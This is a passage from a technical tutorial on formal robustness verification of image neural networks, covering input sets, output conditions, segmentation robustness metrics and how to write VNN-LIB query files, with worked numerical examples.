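A cruder solution is to replace the set with the smallest box that contains it, using each pixel's lowest and highest values in the set. NNV offers this conversion, labeled as an over-approximation because the box usually contains images outside the set. As with a segment inside a box, only a "verified" result is sure to hold for the original set.

If the highest coefficient for the lamp with attack image (1, 0.5) is raised from 0.2 to 0.3, the images run from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.55). The margin rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.25 along this range, so the two-pixel classifier is robust. The box enclosing these images also contains (0.6, 0.55), where the margin is −0.05, but the lamp could produce that image only if it were off for the first pixel and at full strength for the second.

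A counterexample belongs to a segment if the change in each pixel, divided by the attack image's value there, is the same number for every pixel and that number lies within the limits. Where the attack image is 0, the change must also be 0. Here the ratios are 0 and 0.3, so the image is not in the set. With several generators, a linear solver can look for coefficients that satisfy the constraints and reproduce the image. If none exist, the property is still undecided for the original set, which may contain a different counterexample.

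Limits placed after preprocessing can admit images that preprocessing could never produce. For example, many networks for colour photographs accept a grey picture if its values are copied into all three channels. A box, which gives each value its own interval, would let the three copies vary separately, so a grey pixel could turn red. Resizing and blurring also create links between values that a box does not preserve. Standardisation does not cause this problem because it treats each value separately. It is better to treat steps that copy or mix pixels as part of the network and place the limits before them.

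### Whole-number pixels

Constraints over real numbers also allow images with pixel values between those an 8-bit file can store. Again, a property verified over this larger set holds for every image that can be stored, but a violation may occur only at images that can't be.

In grey levels, the image (0.6, 0.4) is (153, 102), and the margin of 0.1 is 25.5 levels. Each level of change in the worst direction reduces the margin by two levels, one for each pixel. The margin is 1.5 levels after a change of 12 levels and −0.5 after a change of 13. If the limit is 0.0505, or about 12.9 levels, the box contains misclassified images, with a lowest margin of −0.001 on the original scale, so the verdict is "violated". But the stored images in the box differ from the original by at most 12 levels at any pixel, and the network classifies all of them correctly.

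Rounding the limits inwards to whole grey levels, here to 12/255, excludes no stored image and changes this verdict to "verified". In a deeper network, a counterexample could still lie between two stored levels. The writer can round it to a stored image in the set and run the network on that image. A misclassification confirms the violation, but a correct classification doesn't rule one out, because another stored image might fail.

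Whole-number arithmetic inside the network is a separate problem. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version of NNV, which can represent rounded weights but does not yet model the fixed-point calculations that some devices use to run a network.

### Limits on the number of changed pixels

An ℓ0 limit caps the number of pixels that may change and usually lets those pixels take any valid value. The constraints described so far cannot express this limit because the set of images it allows is not convex. A convex set contains the line segment between any two of its members. With a limit of one pixel, the images (0.2, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.8) are both allowed variants of (0.6, 0.4), but their midpoint, (0.4, 0.6), changes both pixels. The constraints of an ImageStar always describe a convex set, so no single ImageStar can represent this one.

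An enclosing box is useless for ℓ0 attacks. Any pixel might be among those that change, so the box must give every pixel its full range and therefore contains every possible image. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) point out in *Tight Robustness Certification through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* that a network could be robust on that box only if it classified all images the same.

The convex hull of the allowed images is the smallest convex set that contains them all. Each pixel's change is measured as a fraction of the distance available in that direction. An image is in the hull if every pixel is valid and the fractions add up to no more than t, the number of pixels that may change. For the original (0.6, 0.4) and t = 1, the image (0.3, 0.55) has fractions of 0.5 and 0.25, so it is in the hull even though both of its pixels have changed.

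Verifiers often bound the network's output with linear functions of the pixels, and the minimum of a linear function is easy to find when at most t pixels can change (an ℓ0 limit). It is the function's value at the original image minus the t largest reductions that individual pixels can produce. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen call this method "top-t". The minimum is the same over the hull as over the original set, so enclosing the set in its hull loses no precision at this step.

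The worked example has three inputs between −1 and 1, any two of which may change. One unit computes 2y1 − 3y2 + 7y3, which is 3.95 at the original point (−0.3, 0, 0.65). Changing each input alone could lower this value by at most 1.4, 3 and 11.55, respectively. A box lets all three inputs change, which gives a lower limit of −12. Top-t counts only the two largest reductions, which gives −10.6. At the network's output, the box gives a range of −1 to 32, which leaves the sign undecided, while top-t gives a range of 0.05 to 31.15, which proves the output is positive.

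They also tried dropping the requirement that every pixel be valid and keeping only the limit on the sum of the fractions. With many pixels, this adds almost nothing to the hull's volume, but it lets one pixel use the whole allowance. In the example, the third input could lower the result by twice 11.55, giving a lower limit of −19.15, which is worse than the box's limit. A small increase in volume can therefore make a bound much looser if the extra images lie in a direction that changes the result sharply.

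Top-t is rarely enough by itself. When one pixel could change, it proved 94 of 97 robust cases on one MNIST network but none on four of the other seven networks tested. It works better inside CoVerD, an exact verifier that covers every possible choice of t pixels with larger groups of pixels and checks each group in turn. Top-t's tighter bounds let CoVerD prove larger groups, which made it 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest robust cases (geometric mean 3.16).

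FocusBranch, a later verifier by Deng and colleagues, divides the choices more flexibly. Each subproblem has a group of pixels S and a level l, and allows at most ε − l changed pixels outside S, where ε is now the total number that may change. Suppose S contains pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8, with ε = 4 and l = 2. The subproblem then allows changes to pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6, because only two of them are outside S, but not to pixels 2, 4, 5 and 7, because three are outside.

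FocusBranch first tests a sample of subproblems to estimate which starting level will be fastest. If the bound for a subproblem is too loose, the method either replaces S with several smaller groups that cover the same choices or adds another pixel to the group and raises the level by one. An exact solver handles the subproblems that FocusBranch can no longer divide.

With a limit of five pixels and 30 minutes per case, FocusBranch proved 641 of 740 cases, compared with 375 for CoVerD with top-t and 100 for CoVerD alone. FocusBranch's advantage comes partly from processing many subproblems at once. Its success rate still falls quickly as the pixel limit grows, from 98.8 per cent at four pixels to 86.6 per cent at five and about 57 per cent at six. These rates exclude images for which an attack had already found a counterexample.

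For colour images, the writer must also define what counts as one change. Deng and colleagues count pixels, so a limit of three pixels allows nine colour values to change. The attack they used to find counterexamples in greyscale images counts each colour value separately, so they did not use it on CIFAR-10.

### Video and three-dimensional scans

Tumlin and colleagues extend the ImageStar to video and medical scans with a set called a VolumeStar. Like an ImageStar, it has an anchor, generators and linear constraints, but its anchor is a whole clip or scan and each generator is a pattern of changes across it. The additional dimension can represent the frames of a video or the depth of a scan, according to NNV's *ImageStar & VolumeStar*.

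For a clip, the input constraints must specify how a disturbance behaves over time. A clip of four 28 by 28 frames has 3,136 pixel values, and an ℓ∞ limit gives each one its own coefficient. Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio (2026), in *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks*, observe that such a limit assumes an adversary who can add noise to every frame. Dirt on the lens would stay in place, so 784 coefficients would be enough, each with a generator that repeats the same change in all four frames. A flash with a known pattern needs only one coefficient, and its generator is zero in every frame without the flash. For a light that fades gradually, linear constraints can limit how much a coefficient changes from one frame to the next.

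Tumlin and colleagues tested the independent version on ten four-frame clips of handwritten digits. They verified seven at each of three limits, 1/255, 2/255 and 3/255, in an average of under 40 seconds per clip. The other three were "unknown" at every limit because the approximation was too loose to decide them. Longer clips and larger frames need more generators, which increases memory use and running time.

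## Writing the output condition

The input constraints determine which images a verifier has to cover, and the output condition determines what the network must do on each of them. A classifier normally has to give the reference class c the highest score. If y_j is the score of class j, the condition is

y_c − y_j > 0 for every class j other than c.

A digit classifier has ten classes, so nine differences must be positive. The smallest of them is the margin, so the condition holds exactly when the margin is positive. The two-pixel classifier has only one difference, x1 − x2 − 0.1.

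A verifier could instead bound each score separately and check that the lowest possible y_c is above the highest possible value of every other score. This check never passes a network that isn't robust, but it can fail to confirm one that is. If each pixel of (0.6, 0.4) can change by up to 0.03, y0 ranges from 0.94 to 1.06 and y1 from 0.84 to 0.96. The ranges overlap, so the check is inconclusive. But y0 is 0.94 only when the second pixel is 0.37, and y1 is 0.96 only when it is 0.43, so no image produces both. In fact, y0 − y1 never falls below 0.04, so the classifier is robust. Hashemi and colleagues compare separate ranges in this way, so some output pixels they count as unknown may never change their label.

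In networks that convert their scores into probabilities, the layer that does so is called softmax:

p_j = exp(y_j) / (exp(y_1) + … + exp(y_K)), where K is the number of classes.

The softmax denominator is the same for every class, so p_c / p_j = exp(y_c − y_j), which is above 1 exactly when y_c is above y_j. Removing the softmax layer before verification therefore doesn't change any answer, and the verifier no longer has to approximate exponentials.

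The output condition must specify whether a tie counts as correct. When each pixel of (0.6, 0.4) can change by exactly 0.05, the worst image is (0.55, 0.45), where both classes score 1.0. The property is false if class 0 must score strictly higher and true if a tie is enough. It is safer to count ties as failures, because software often breaks them by returning whichever class comes first in its list, regardless of the image. If ties were allowed, a broken network that gives every class a score of zero on every image would also pass for any reference class.

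In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) define a language for verification queries that has both strict and non-strict comparisons. They also point out that verifiers often treat a network as computing with real numbers, although the deployed network rounds its results, so a very small lead could disappear. Requiring y_c to lead by at least some δ larger than the rounding error rules out ties and keeps rounding from erasing the lead.

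### True label or predicted label

The output condition can use either the true label or the label the network assigns to the clean image. The choice matters only for misclassified images, but it can change a reported result by several percentage points.

If the output condition requires the true label, a misclassified image normally fails at once, because the clean image is itself a counterexample. If it requires the predicted label instead, the verifier may prove that the network gives the same wrong answer throughout the input set. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) use both labels in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*. Their robustness radius, the size of the smallest disturbance that produces a wrong answer, is zero for a misclassified image. They call the version based on the clean prediction "stability" and propose it for deployed networks,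 where no true label is available.

In a hypothetical example, a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly. A verifier proves that the predicted class stays constant for 72 of those 90 and for 6 of the 10 misclassified images.

| Reference class | Images counted | Share verified |
|---|---|---|
| True label | All 100 | 72% |
| Predicted label | All 100 | 78% |
| Either | The 90 classified correctly | 80% |

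All three percentages come from the same proofs. Reporting only "80 per cent verified" leaves out the ten images the network misclassified, while reporting "78 per cent" counts six of them as successes.

A misclassified image can still pass verification if the input set excludes the original, as the darkening attack's set usually does. Suppose the image (0.55, 0.5) has true class 0, but the two-pixel classifier assigns it to class 1, with a margin of −0.05 for class 0. If the attack darkens the second pixel by between 0.09 and 0.1, the margin for class 0 rises to between 0.04 and 0.05, so the network classifies every image in the set correctly. The verdict is then "verified" if the output condition uses the true label and "violated" if it uses the predicted one.

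### Negating the condition

Most verifiers search for a counterexample, so the writer has to describe failure instead of success. For a network with three classes and reference class 0, the negation takes three steps:

1. The property is that, for every image in the input set, y0 > y1 and y0 > y2.
2. The property is false if, for at least one image in the set, those two inequalities do not both hold.
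3. They do not both hold when y1 ≥ y0 or y2 ≥ y0.

Negating the property changes "every image" to "at least one image", "and" to "or", and each strict inequality to a non-strict one in the other direction. For a digit classifier, this gives a disjunction, which is nine alternatives joined by "or". The verifier must rule out all nine to prove the property, but an image that satisfies any one of them is a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes this convention, in which a specification defines a counterexample and robustness over a box becomes a disjunction in which the network predicts any of the other classes.

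Each alternative needs only one inequality. If class 1 scores higher than class 0, class 0 cannot have the highest score, even if another class scores higher than class 1.

An easy mistake is to reverse the inequalities but keep the "and". The condition then becomes y1 ≥ y0 and y2 ≥ y0, which holds only for images where class 0 has the lowest score or ties for it. An image with scores of 2, 3 and 1 is misclassified because class 1 scores highest, but it doesn't meet this condition because class 2 scores below class 0. The verifier could correctly report that no image meets the condition while the network misclassifies many of them. A test with two classes would not reveal the mistake, because there is only one inequality to negate.

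Leaving out a class has a similar effect. The introductory example by Roy and colleagues has a single output line, Y0 ≤ Y1. That line fully describes failure for a two-class network with reference class 0, but in a ten-class network it would miss every image where class 0 scores higher than class 1 and lower than another class.

### Targeted attacks, top-k answers and minimum confidence

Some applications need a different requirement. The table gives the counterexample for the standard condition and for four alternatives, where t is a class an attacker wants the network to predict.

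| Requirement for every image | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| c has the highest score | At least one other class scores as high as c or higher |
| c scores higher than t | t scores as high as c or higher |
| t never has the highest score | t scores at least as high as every other class |
| c is among the k highest scores | At least k other classes score as high as c or higher |
| c leads by at least δ | At least one other class is less than δ behind c |

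The second and third rows are both reasonable ways to write a targeted attack, but they are not equivalent. Suppose an attacker wants a network to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and an altered photograph scores 2 for "stop", 3 for "speed limit" and 5 for "give way". The photograph is a counterexample to the second row, because "speed limit" scores higher than "stop", but not to the third, because the network classifies it as "give way". Neither requirement guarantees the right answer, since a third class may score highest.

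A top-k requirement is common when a classifier has many similar classes, such as breeds of dog. Its counterexample, written out in full, needs one alternative for every group of k other classes, in which all k score at least as high as c. There are 84 groups with ten classes and k = 3, but about 8.2 trillion with 1,000 classes and k = 5, so the writer needs a verifier that can count the classes that score at least as high as c.

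Softmax matters again if the network must give the reference class a probability of at least q. With two classes, this means requiring a lead of at least ln(q / (1 − q)). The two-pixel classifier's lead of 0.1 on its clean image gives class 0 a probability of 52.5 per cent, and a probability of 60 per cent would require a lead of 0.405.

With more classes, the exact condition is that the sum of exp(y_j − y_c) over all the other classes is at most (1 − q) / q. This is not linear, but a lead of

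ln((K − 1) · q / (1 − q))

over each of the other classes is always enough. For ten classes and a probability of 90 per cent, that lead is 4.39. Using the two-class formula by mistake gives 2.20, and if all nine other classes are exactly that far behind, the probability of the reference class is 50 per cent. The larger lead is stricter than necessary when only one or two classes are close, so a "violated" verdict needs a check against the actual probability.

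### Networks that label every pixel

Pal and colleagues defined the UBAA for segmentation networks, which produce a set of class scores for each pixel. The NNV tutorial gives the example of a 128 by 128 image with 11 classes, which produces 180,224 scores. Requiring every pixel to keep its label would take 163,840 inequalities, ten for each pixel, and a single pixel changing label at the edge of a road would violate the property.

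Pal and colleagues argue that the property for classifiers does not carry over directly, because a cluster of pixels, rather than any single pixel, identifies an object. They use measures from the 2021 paper by Tran and colleagues, such as the percentage of output pixels that are provably robust.

To compute these measures, the verifier lists the classes that could have the highest score at each pixel. The ImageStar paper by Tran and colleagues finds similar candidates for the maximum value in a classifier's max-pooling layers. In its example, one value is 4 + α, with α between −2 and 2, and another is 3. The first is larger only when α is above −1, so either could be the maximum and both are candidates. When the candidates are classes, the reference class is the only candidate at a robust pixel, one of several at an unknown pixel, and not a candidate at a non-robust pixel.

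The robustness value (RV) is the share of robust pixels:

RV = N_robust / N_pixels × 100%.

The robustness sensitivity (RS) is the average number of output pixels lost for each input pixel attacked:

RS = (N_nonrobust + N_unknown) / N_attacked.

Robust IoU is based on intersection over union, a standard measure of how well two labelled images agree. For one class p, IoU_p is the number of pixels that have label p in both images, divided by the number that have it in at least one. Averaging over L classes gives

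RIoU = (IoU_1 + … + IoU_L) / L.

RV is the percentage of pixels whose labels no disturbance changes. Different pixels may fail under different disturbances, so RV is not a condition on the output for any single image. Suppose one disturbance changes only the first pixel's label in a 16-pixel image, another changes only the second's, and no disturbance changes the rest. The RV is 14/16, or 87.5 per cent, although every disturbed image has at least 15 correctly labelled pixels. The writer therefore has to obtain a verdict for each pixel and count the robust ones.

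Massena and colleagues observe that the literature has no clear definition of robustness for segmentation. They compute a lower bound on the share of pixels that stay correct under any single perturbation. For the 16-pixel image, the true worst-case share is 15/16, or 93.75 per cent. RV cannot exceed the true worst-case share if both use the same reference labels, so a high RV is a stronger claim than an equally high worst-case share.

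Their method uses networks that limit how fast the scores can change as the image changes. From each pixel's margin, it computes how large a disturbance must be to change that pixel's label, then counts how many of the weakest pixels' labels an attacker could change together within a given disturbance size. For street scenes of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and disturbances of ℓ2 size up to 0.1, it guaranteed that an average of 81.8 per cent of pixels would stay correct. The calculation took about 0.1 seconds per image.

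### The four-by-four example

Pal and colleagues illustrate their measures with the 4 by 4 image in which two pixels can each darken from 254 to 253. On the clean image, the network labels three pixels as the digit 1 and the other 13 as background. They then assume that the attack makes the network label two background pixels as the digit 7.

Fourteen of the 16 pixels keep their label, so RV is 14/16 = 0.875. The attack changes two input pixels and two output pixels fail, so RS is 2/2 = 1. Robust IoU takes a separate calculation for each label:

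- Background has 11 pixels in both images and 13 in at least one, which gives 11/13.
- The digit 1 has the same three pixels in both, which gives 1.
- The digit 7 has no pixels in the clean image and two in the attacked one, which gives 0.

The average is (11/13 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.6154.

Counting 7 as a third label makes the network fail in this example, where Pal and colleagues require a robust IoU of at least 0.8. Averaging over only the two labels in the clean image would give 0.923, which would pass. The result also depends on which wrong label the network assigns. If the two pixels had become a 1 instead of a 7, the IoU would be 11/13 for background and 3/5 for the digit, averaging 0.723. This is higher than 0.6154, even though the error would change the shape of the only digit in the image.

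RV must be at least 0.9, so 0.875 fails. For RS, the text of the example sets an upper limit of 100, but the accompanying query sets it at 0.8. The network's RS of 1 meets the limit in the text but not the one in the query.

### The test on 100 digits

Pal and colleagues also tested three networks that segment images of single handwritten digits. They attacked up to one, two, three, four or five pixels in each of 100 randomly chosen images, darkening each pixel by one of the 255 grey levels, and averaged the results. RV and robust IoU fell steadily as the number of attacked pixels rose, but RS had no consistent trend.

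Average RV stayed above 0.9998, so a 784-pixel image lost less than a sixth of a pixel on average, and robust IoU stayed above 0.97. Some pixels counted as lost may have kept their labels, because the verification method was approximate. But the attack was extremely weak, so these results provide little evidence about disturbances that a person might notice.

Pal and colleagues almost certainly compared each pixel's label with the network's own output on the clean image, so a pixel with a wrong but constant label counted as robust. They describe robust pixels as those that keep their "correct classification", which suggests the true labels, but the three networks label only about 97 per cent of pixels correctly on clean images. If a robust pixel had to match its true label, an average RV above 99.98 per cent would be almost impossible unless the 100 images were exceptionally easy.

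### When averages hide small objects

The average over pixels can be high even when an entire object is lost. An RV requirement of 0.9 allows 78 of the 784 pixels in a digit image to change, and all 78 could belong to the same object.

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) found this problem in networks trained to resist attack. They ran ten attacks on each image, allowing every pixel value to change by up to 8/255, and kept the most damaging result. In one pair of photographs, the attacks removed some small birds from the network's output, while more of a large bird remained.

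In one of the two datasets, a collection of everyday photographs, 74 per cent of the pixels were background. Under attack on that dataset, one network still labelled 46 per cent of all pixels correctly but only 9 per cent of object pixels, so most of its apparent robustness was in the background.

IoU is less dominated by background because it gives each class equal weight, but it can still hide errors on small objects. Halmosi and colleagues compare two ways of averaging it. The usual way adds up the pixels of a class across all images before dividing, so large objects count for more. The alternative computes IoU for each image and then averages the results.

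In an invented example, one photograph contains a bird of 900 pixels, which the network labels perfectly under attack, and another contains a bird of 100 pixels, which it misses entirely. Pooling the pixels from both photographs gives the bird class an IoU of 900/1,000, or 0.9. Averaging the IoUs of the two photographs gives (1 + 0)/2, or 0.5. If each photograph has 10,000 pixels, the network labels 99.5 per cent of all pixels correctly.

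The gap was just as clear in a real network. On clean images, one of the most robust models averaged 72 per cent when adding up pixels first and 74 per cent when averaging over images. Under attack, these averages fell to 33 and 13 per cent. Halmosi and colleagues attribute the gap to training that protects large objects at the expense of small ones, and the networks' labelled images support that explanation.

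These attacks were much stronger than darkening up to five pixels by one level, so the findings do not contradict Pal and colleagues' results, but they do show that RV is a poor safety requirement by itself. Pal and colleagues' robust IoU is safer because they compute it for each image. However, it still averages over classes, and when an image contains several objects of the same class, the network can miss the smallest one with little effect on the score.

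A more direct solution is to write the condition for the pixels that matter. Massena and colleagues do this for a network that marks polyps, small growths on the lining of the bowel, in endoscope images. They limit the false negative rate, the share of true polyp pixels that the network misses, so correctly labelled background cannot improve the result. For disturbances with an ℓ2 size of up to 0.1, they could guarantee only that the network would miss at most 61.2 per cent of polyp pixels, and at 0.3 this bound rose to 87.1 per cent. The true worst-case rates may be lower, because their method allows for changes in the scores that no disturbed image could produce.

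## Putting the property in a query file

A verifier usually receives the network as an ONNX file and the property as a file written in the VNN-LIB language. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, has required both since 2021.

ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) stores a network as a graph of standard operations, such as matrix multiplication, addition and ReLU, along with the trained weights. The two-pixel classifier needs only a ReLU, a multiplication by a 2 by 2 matrix, and an addition for the constant 0.1.

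VNN-LIB takes its notation from SMT-LIB, an older language for general-purpose logic solvers. Operators come first, so "X_0 is at most 0.64" becomes `(<= X_0 0.64)`. The variables X_0, X_1, ... are the network's inputs, and Y_0, Y_1, ... are its outputs. Each `assert` line adds a condition, and all the conditions must hold at the same time. A semicolon starts a comment.

### Sat, unsat and the two-pixel query

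A solver can determine only whether some input meets all the conditions in a file, so the file contains the negated output condition, and any input that meets all the conditions is a counterexample. The solver returns "sat" (satisfiable) if a counterexample exists, meaning the property is violated, and "unsat" if none exists, meaning the property is verified. Ladner and colleagues give this rule for VNN-COMP 2026.

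For the image (0.6, 0.4), with each pixel free to change by up to 0.04, the query in VNN-LIB 1.0 is:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)

; the box around the image
(assert (>= X_0 0.56))
(assert (<= X_0 0.64))
(assert (>= X_1 0.36))
(assert (<= X_1 0.44))

; failure: class 1 scores as high as class 0 or higher
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
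```

The right answer is "unsat" because even the worst image in the box, (0.56, 0.44), scores 1.0 for class 0 and only 0.98 for class 1. If the limit were 0.06, the box would include (0.54, 0.46), which scores 1.02 for class 1 and 1.0 for class 0. The answer would then be "sat", and the solver would return that image or another counterexample.

The same query in VNN-LIB 2.0, following the grammar that Roy and colleagues give, is:

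```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)

(declare-network classifier
  (declare-input X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,2]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.56))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 0.64))
(assert (>= X[0,1] 0.36))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 0.44))
(assert (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,1]))
```

The shape `[1,2]` means one row of two numbers, and it must match the shape in the ONNX file. Indices start at zero, so `X[0,1]` is the second pixel. The names X and Y can now be anything, because the solver matches inputs and outputs to the network by their order.

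With more classes, the alternatives must share one assertion, because separate `assert` lines are combined with "and". For three classes and reference class 0, the output line in version 1.0 is `(assert (or (<= Y_0 Y_1) (<= Y_0 Y_2)))`.

The input side can also contain alternatives, so one query can cover several boxes. Such a query can express an ℓ0 limit of one pixel as one box per pixel, although a 28 by 28 image would need 784 boxes and over 1.2 million comparisons.

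### Attacks with a shared coefficient

A UBAA with one shared coefficient is harder to write than a box because the query has no variable for the coefficient. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) points out that a query may refer only to the network's inputs and outputs, so the writer has to eliminate the coefficient by algebra.

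Take the lamp with attack image (1, 0.5) and a coefficient t between 0 and 0.3. The pixels are X_0 = 0.6 + t and X_1 = 0.4 + 0.5t. Solving the first equation for t and substituting into the second gives X_1 = 0.1 + 0.5·X_0. In version 2.0 the input constraints become:

```
(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.6))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 0.9))
(assert (== X[0,1] (+ 0.1 (* 0.5 X[0,0]))))
```

With these lines, the answer is "unsat". If the writer replaces the equation with the second pixel's own range, 0.4 to 0.55, the query covers the enclosing box and the answer changes to "sat".

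Some tools cannot read the equation. The file loader described in NNV's *ONNX & VNNLIB Support* turns the input constraints into a list of lower limits and a list of upper limits, which cannot represent a link between pixels. Published descriptions also differ on whether version 1.0 allowed such links. Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic constraints among the things it could not express, while Roy and colleagues write that both versions have the same arithmetic operations.

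Adding layers in front of the classifier, so that t becomes the input, avoids the problem. But the verified file then differs from the one in use. Roy and colleagues see the same drawback in the common practice of merging several networks into one ONNX file.

### Pal and colleagues' listing

Pal and colleagues print a complete query for their 4 by 4 image, in which the two pixels that can darken are inputs 4 and 13. The input half of the query defines the box correctly, provided the solver numbers the pixels in the same order as the query's writer.

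The listing numbers the pixels column by column, so input 4 is the top pixel of the second column. A solver that numbers them row by row would treat input 4 as the first pixel of the second row. This would swap rows and columns throughout the image, turning the dark vertical stroke of the digit 1 into a horizontal one, and the solver's verdict would apply to a different image.

Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) set out the rules for version 1.0 in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, but they give two conflicting orders for numbering pixels. Their text specifies row-major order, which counts along each row. The formula beneath it multiplies the column number by the number of rows and adds the row number, which counts down each column. For the top pixel of the second column in an image with four rows, row-major order gives 1 and the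 formula gives 4. They recommend avoiding this problem by writing the row and column numbers separately, as in X_0-1. Version 2.0 requires separate indices.

The output half of the listing has a more serious fault. It has one line per pixel, and each line asserts the label the pixel should have, such as `(assert (== Y_8 1))`. A solver that follows the competition's convention would therefore search for an image on which the network gets all sixteen labels right. It would find one easily, since the box includes the original image.

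| Behaviour of the network in the box | Answer to the listing | Reading under the convention | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels right on every image | sat | Violated | Verified |
| All labels right on some images only | sat | Violated | Violated |
| At least one label wrong on every image | unsat | Verified | Violated |

The reading in the middle row is right only by accident, and the solver would return an image that the network handles correctly. The intended property needs a single assertion with sixteen alternatives, beginning `(assert (or (!= Y_0 10) (!= Y_1 10)` and continuing to Y_15. The label 10 stands for background. If the ONNX file produced scores instead of labels, it would have 176 outputs, 11 for each pixel, and the assertion would need 160 alternatives.

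The confusion is understandable, because Demarchi and colleagues' example for a car's cruise control also states what should happen, which is that the suggested acceleration should lie between −3 and 1. The competition's convention would require the query to describe an acceleration below −3 or above 1. Pal and colleagues calculated their published results from NNV's output sets, so the direction of these lines probably did not affect those results, but it would affect anyone who gave the listing to a competition verifier.

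A final block sets limits on RV, RS and robust IoU as if they were variables, but no line declares them or connects them to the network. A strict parser would reject the names. A solver that accepted them could assign them any values within the limits, so the lines would not constrain the network. These measures must be calculated separately after verification, and the writer would still have to choose between the two conflicting limits for RS.

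### Four faults in version 1.0

Roy and colleagues identify four faults in VNN-LIB 1.0. The most basic is that it had no formal syntax, so each team wrote its own parser and the parsers accepted different files. The naming rule also varied. Demarchi and colleagues require variable names to match those in the ONNX file, while Roy and colleagues describe a convention in which any name beginning with X is an input.

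Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB has an official grammar and ready-made parsers. Daggitt (2025) reports in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* that these parsers run between 2 and 1,000 times faster than those in some existing verifiers. They do not help teams that keep their own parsers. For example, Agate, an entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, had a custom parser that could not yet read strict inequalities.

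Version 1.0 also allowed only one network, with one input and one output. This was enough to specify local robustness, but not to compare a classifier with a compressed copy of itself, or to check that a brighter lamp never lowers a score, which requires running the same network on two images. Version 2.0 allows several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and gives access to values inside the network. The writer can declare that two networks are identical, or that they have the same structure but different weights, so that the solver can reuse results from one when analyzing the other.

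The third fault was that the writer could not specify a number type. A query in version 2.0 must give one. With `float32`, the query concerns the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use when they run. With `real`, the writer lets the solver treat the network as a function on exact real numbers and accepts that rounding may make the result wrong. Declaring `real` records this assumption but doesn't make a proof more reliable. Roy and colleagues included it because many existing solvers assume exact arithmetic and would otherwise fail to comply with the standard.

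Finally, version 1.0 had no formal semantics, meaning no exact rule for turning a file into a mathematical question. Without one, nobody could prove that a solver or a query generator was correct. Version 2.0 defines the question as whether, given the networks, some assignment of values to the inputs makes every assertion true. Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to make sure its parts are consistent.

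A query's meaning still depends on the network's meaning, and ONNX has no formal semantics either. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) found that the ONNX documentation defines convolution, the main operation in most image networks, in one general sentence with no formula. Version 2.0 works around this by listing what a network format must define and leaving the definitions to ONNX. A working group has been preparing a precise version of part of ONNX since 2024, but by 2026 it had not announced a release date.

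### The versions in use in 2026

Daggitt (2025) circulated a draft of version 2.0 in July 2025, in *Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard*, and released the final document that December. At VNN-COMP 2026, all 24 benchmarks in the regular track came in both 1.0 and 2.0, while four of the six in the extended track came only in 2.0. Tools used the 1.0 file when the 2.0 file contained something they did not support, and one entrant, SobolBox, accepted only 1.0. The organisers aim to use only 2.0 in 2027.

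Producing both files is still worthwhile for an ordinary robustness query. Verifiers that conform to version 2.0 have a command that reports what they support, and VNN-LIB's solver database collects these reports. Query writers can search the database for tools that handle a particular kind of arithmetic or ONNX operation, such as the linear equation in the lamp query.

### Higher-level languages

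Query files are long and hard to read. For one 28 by 28 digit, a version 1.0 file in the style above needs 794 declarations, 1,568 limits and an output condition, or 2,363 lines to express one line of mathematics. Version 2.0 shortens the declarations but still needs a pair of limits for every pixel. All the numbers are in the network's own units, after any normalisation, so someone who knows the intended disturbance cannot easily check them.

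*Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, presents a language in which the writer states the property in meaningful units and a compiler produces the queries. The example is a network that steers a car in a crosswind. The network takes the current and previous readings of the car's distance from the centre of the road. Both readings lie between −4 and 4 metres, but the network expects them on a scale from 0 to 1. The property is that whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, the network's output plus twice the current reading minus the previous one lies between −1.25 and 1.25.

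The compiler converts the limit of 3.25 metres to a range from 0.09375 to 0.90625. It also produces two queries, one for each way of breaking the property. With x0 and x1 for the scaled readings and y0 for the output, the condition for a result that is too low is

16·x0 − 8·x1 + y0 ≤ 2.75.

The number 2.75 is not in the original property, but comes from substituting 8·x0 − 4 and 8·x1 − 4 for the readings in metres and moving the constants to one side. An engineer could check the version in metres, but would struggle to spot a mistake in this one. The property holds if both queries return "unsat".

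Cordeiro and colleagues show how to write local robustness in Vehicle for image classifiers. The compiler negates the property and repeats it for each image in a dataset.

The approach suits UBAAs because the writer can state the definition directly: for every t between l and u, the network classifies x + t·a correctly. The compiler then eliminates t with the same algebra used for the lamp query. A general method for solving such equations takes time proportional to the cube of the number of inputs, or about 480 million steps for 784 pixels. The compilation algorithm by Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey took time proportional to the number of inputs on the properties they tested. The compiled query still contains equations between pixels, so it needs a verifier that can read them.

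The language also cannot combine "there exists" and "for all" in one nested statement, because solvers accept only "there exists". The statement "There is a limit U such that, for all coefficients up to U, the class stays the same" combines both, so no single query can find the unknown bound U.

Vehicle supports fewer verifiers than CAISAR, a rival platform that sends one specification to many tools. Both add a compiler that could contain mistakes. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey describe the reasoning behind their algorithm in detail, but its output should get the same tests as a handwritten file.

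### Testing a file before trusting it

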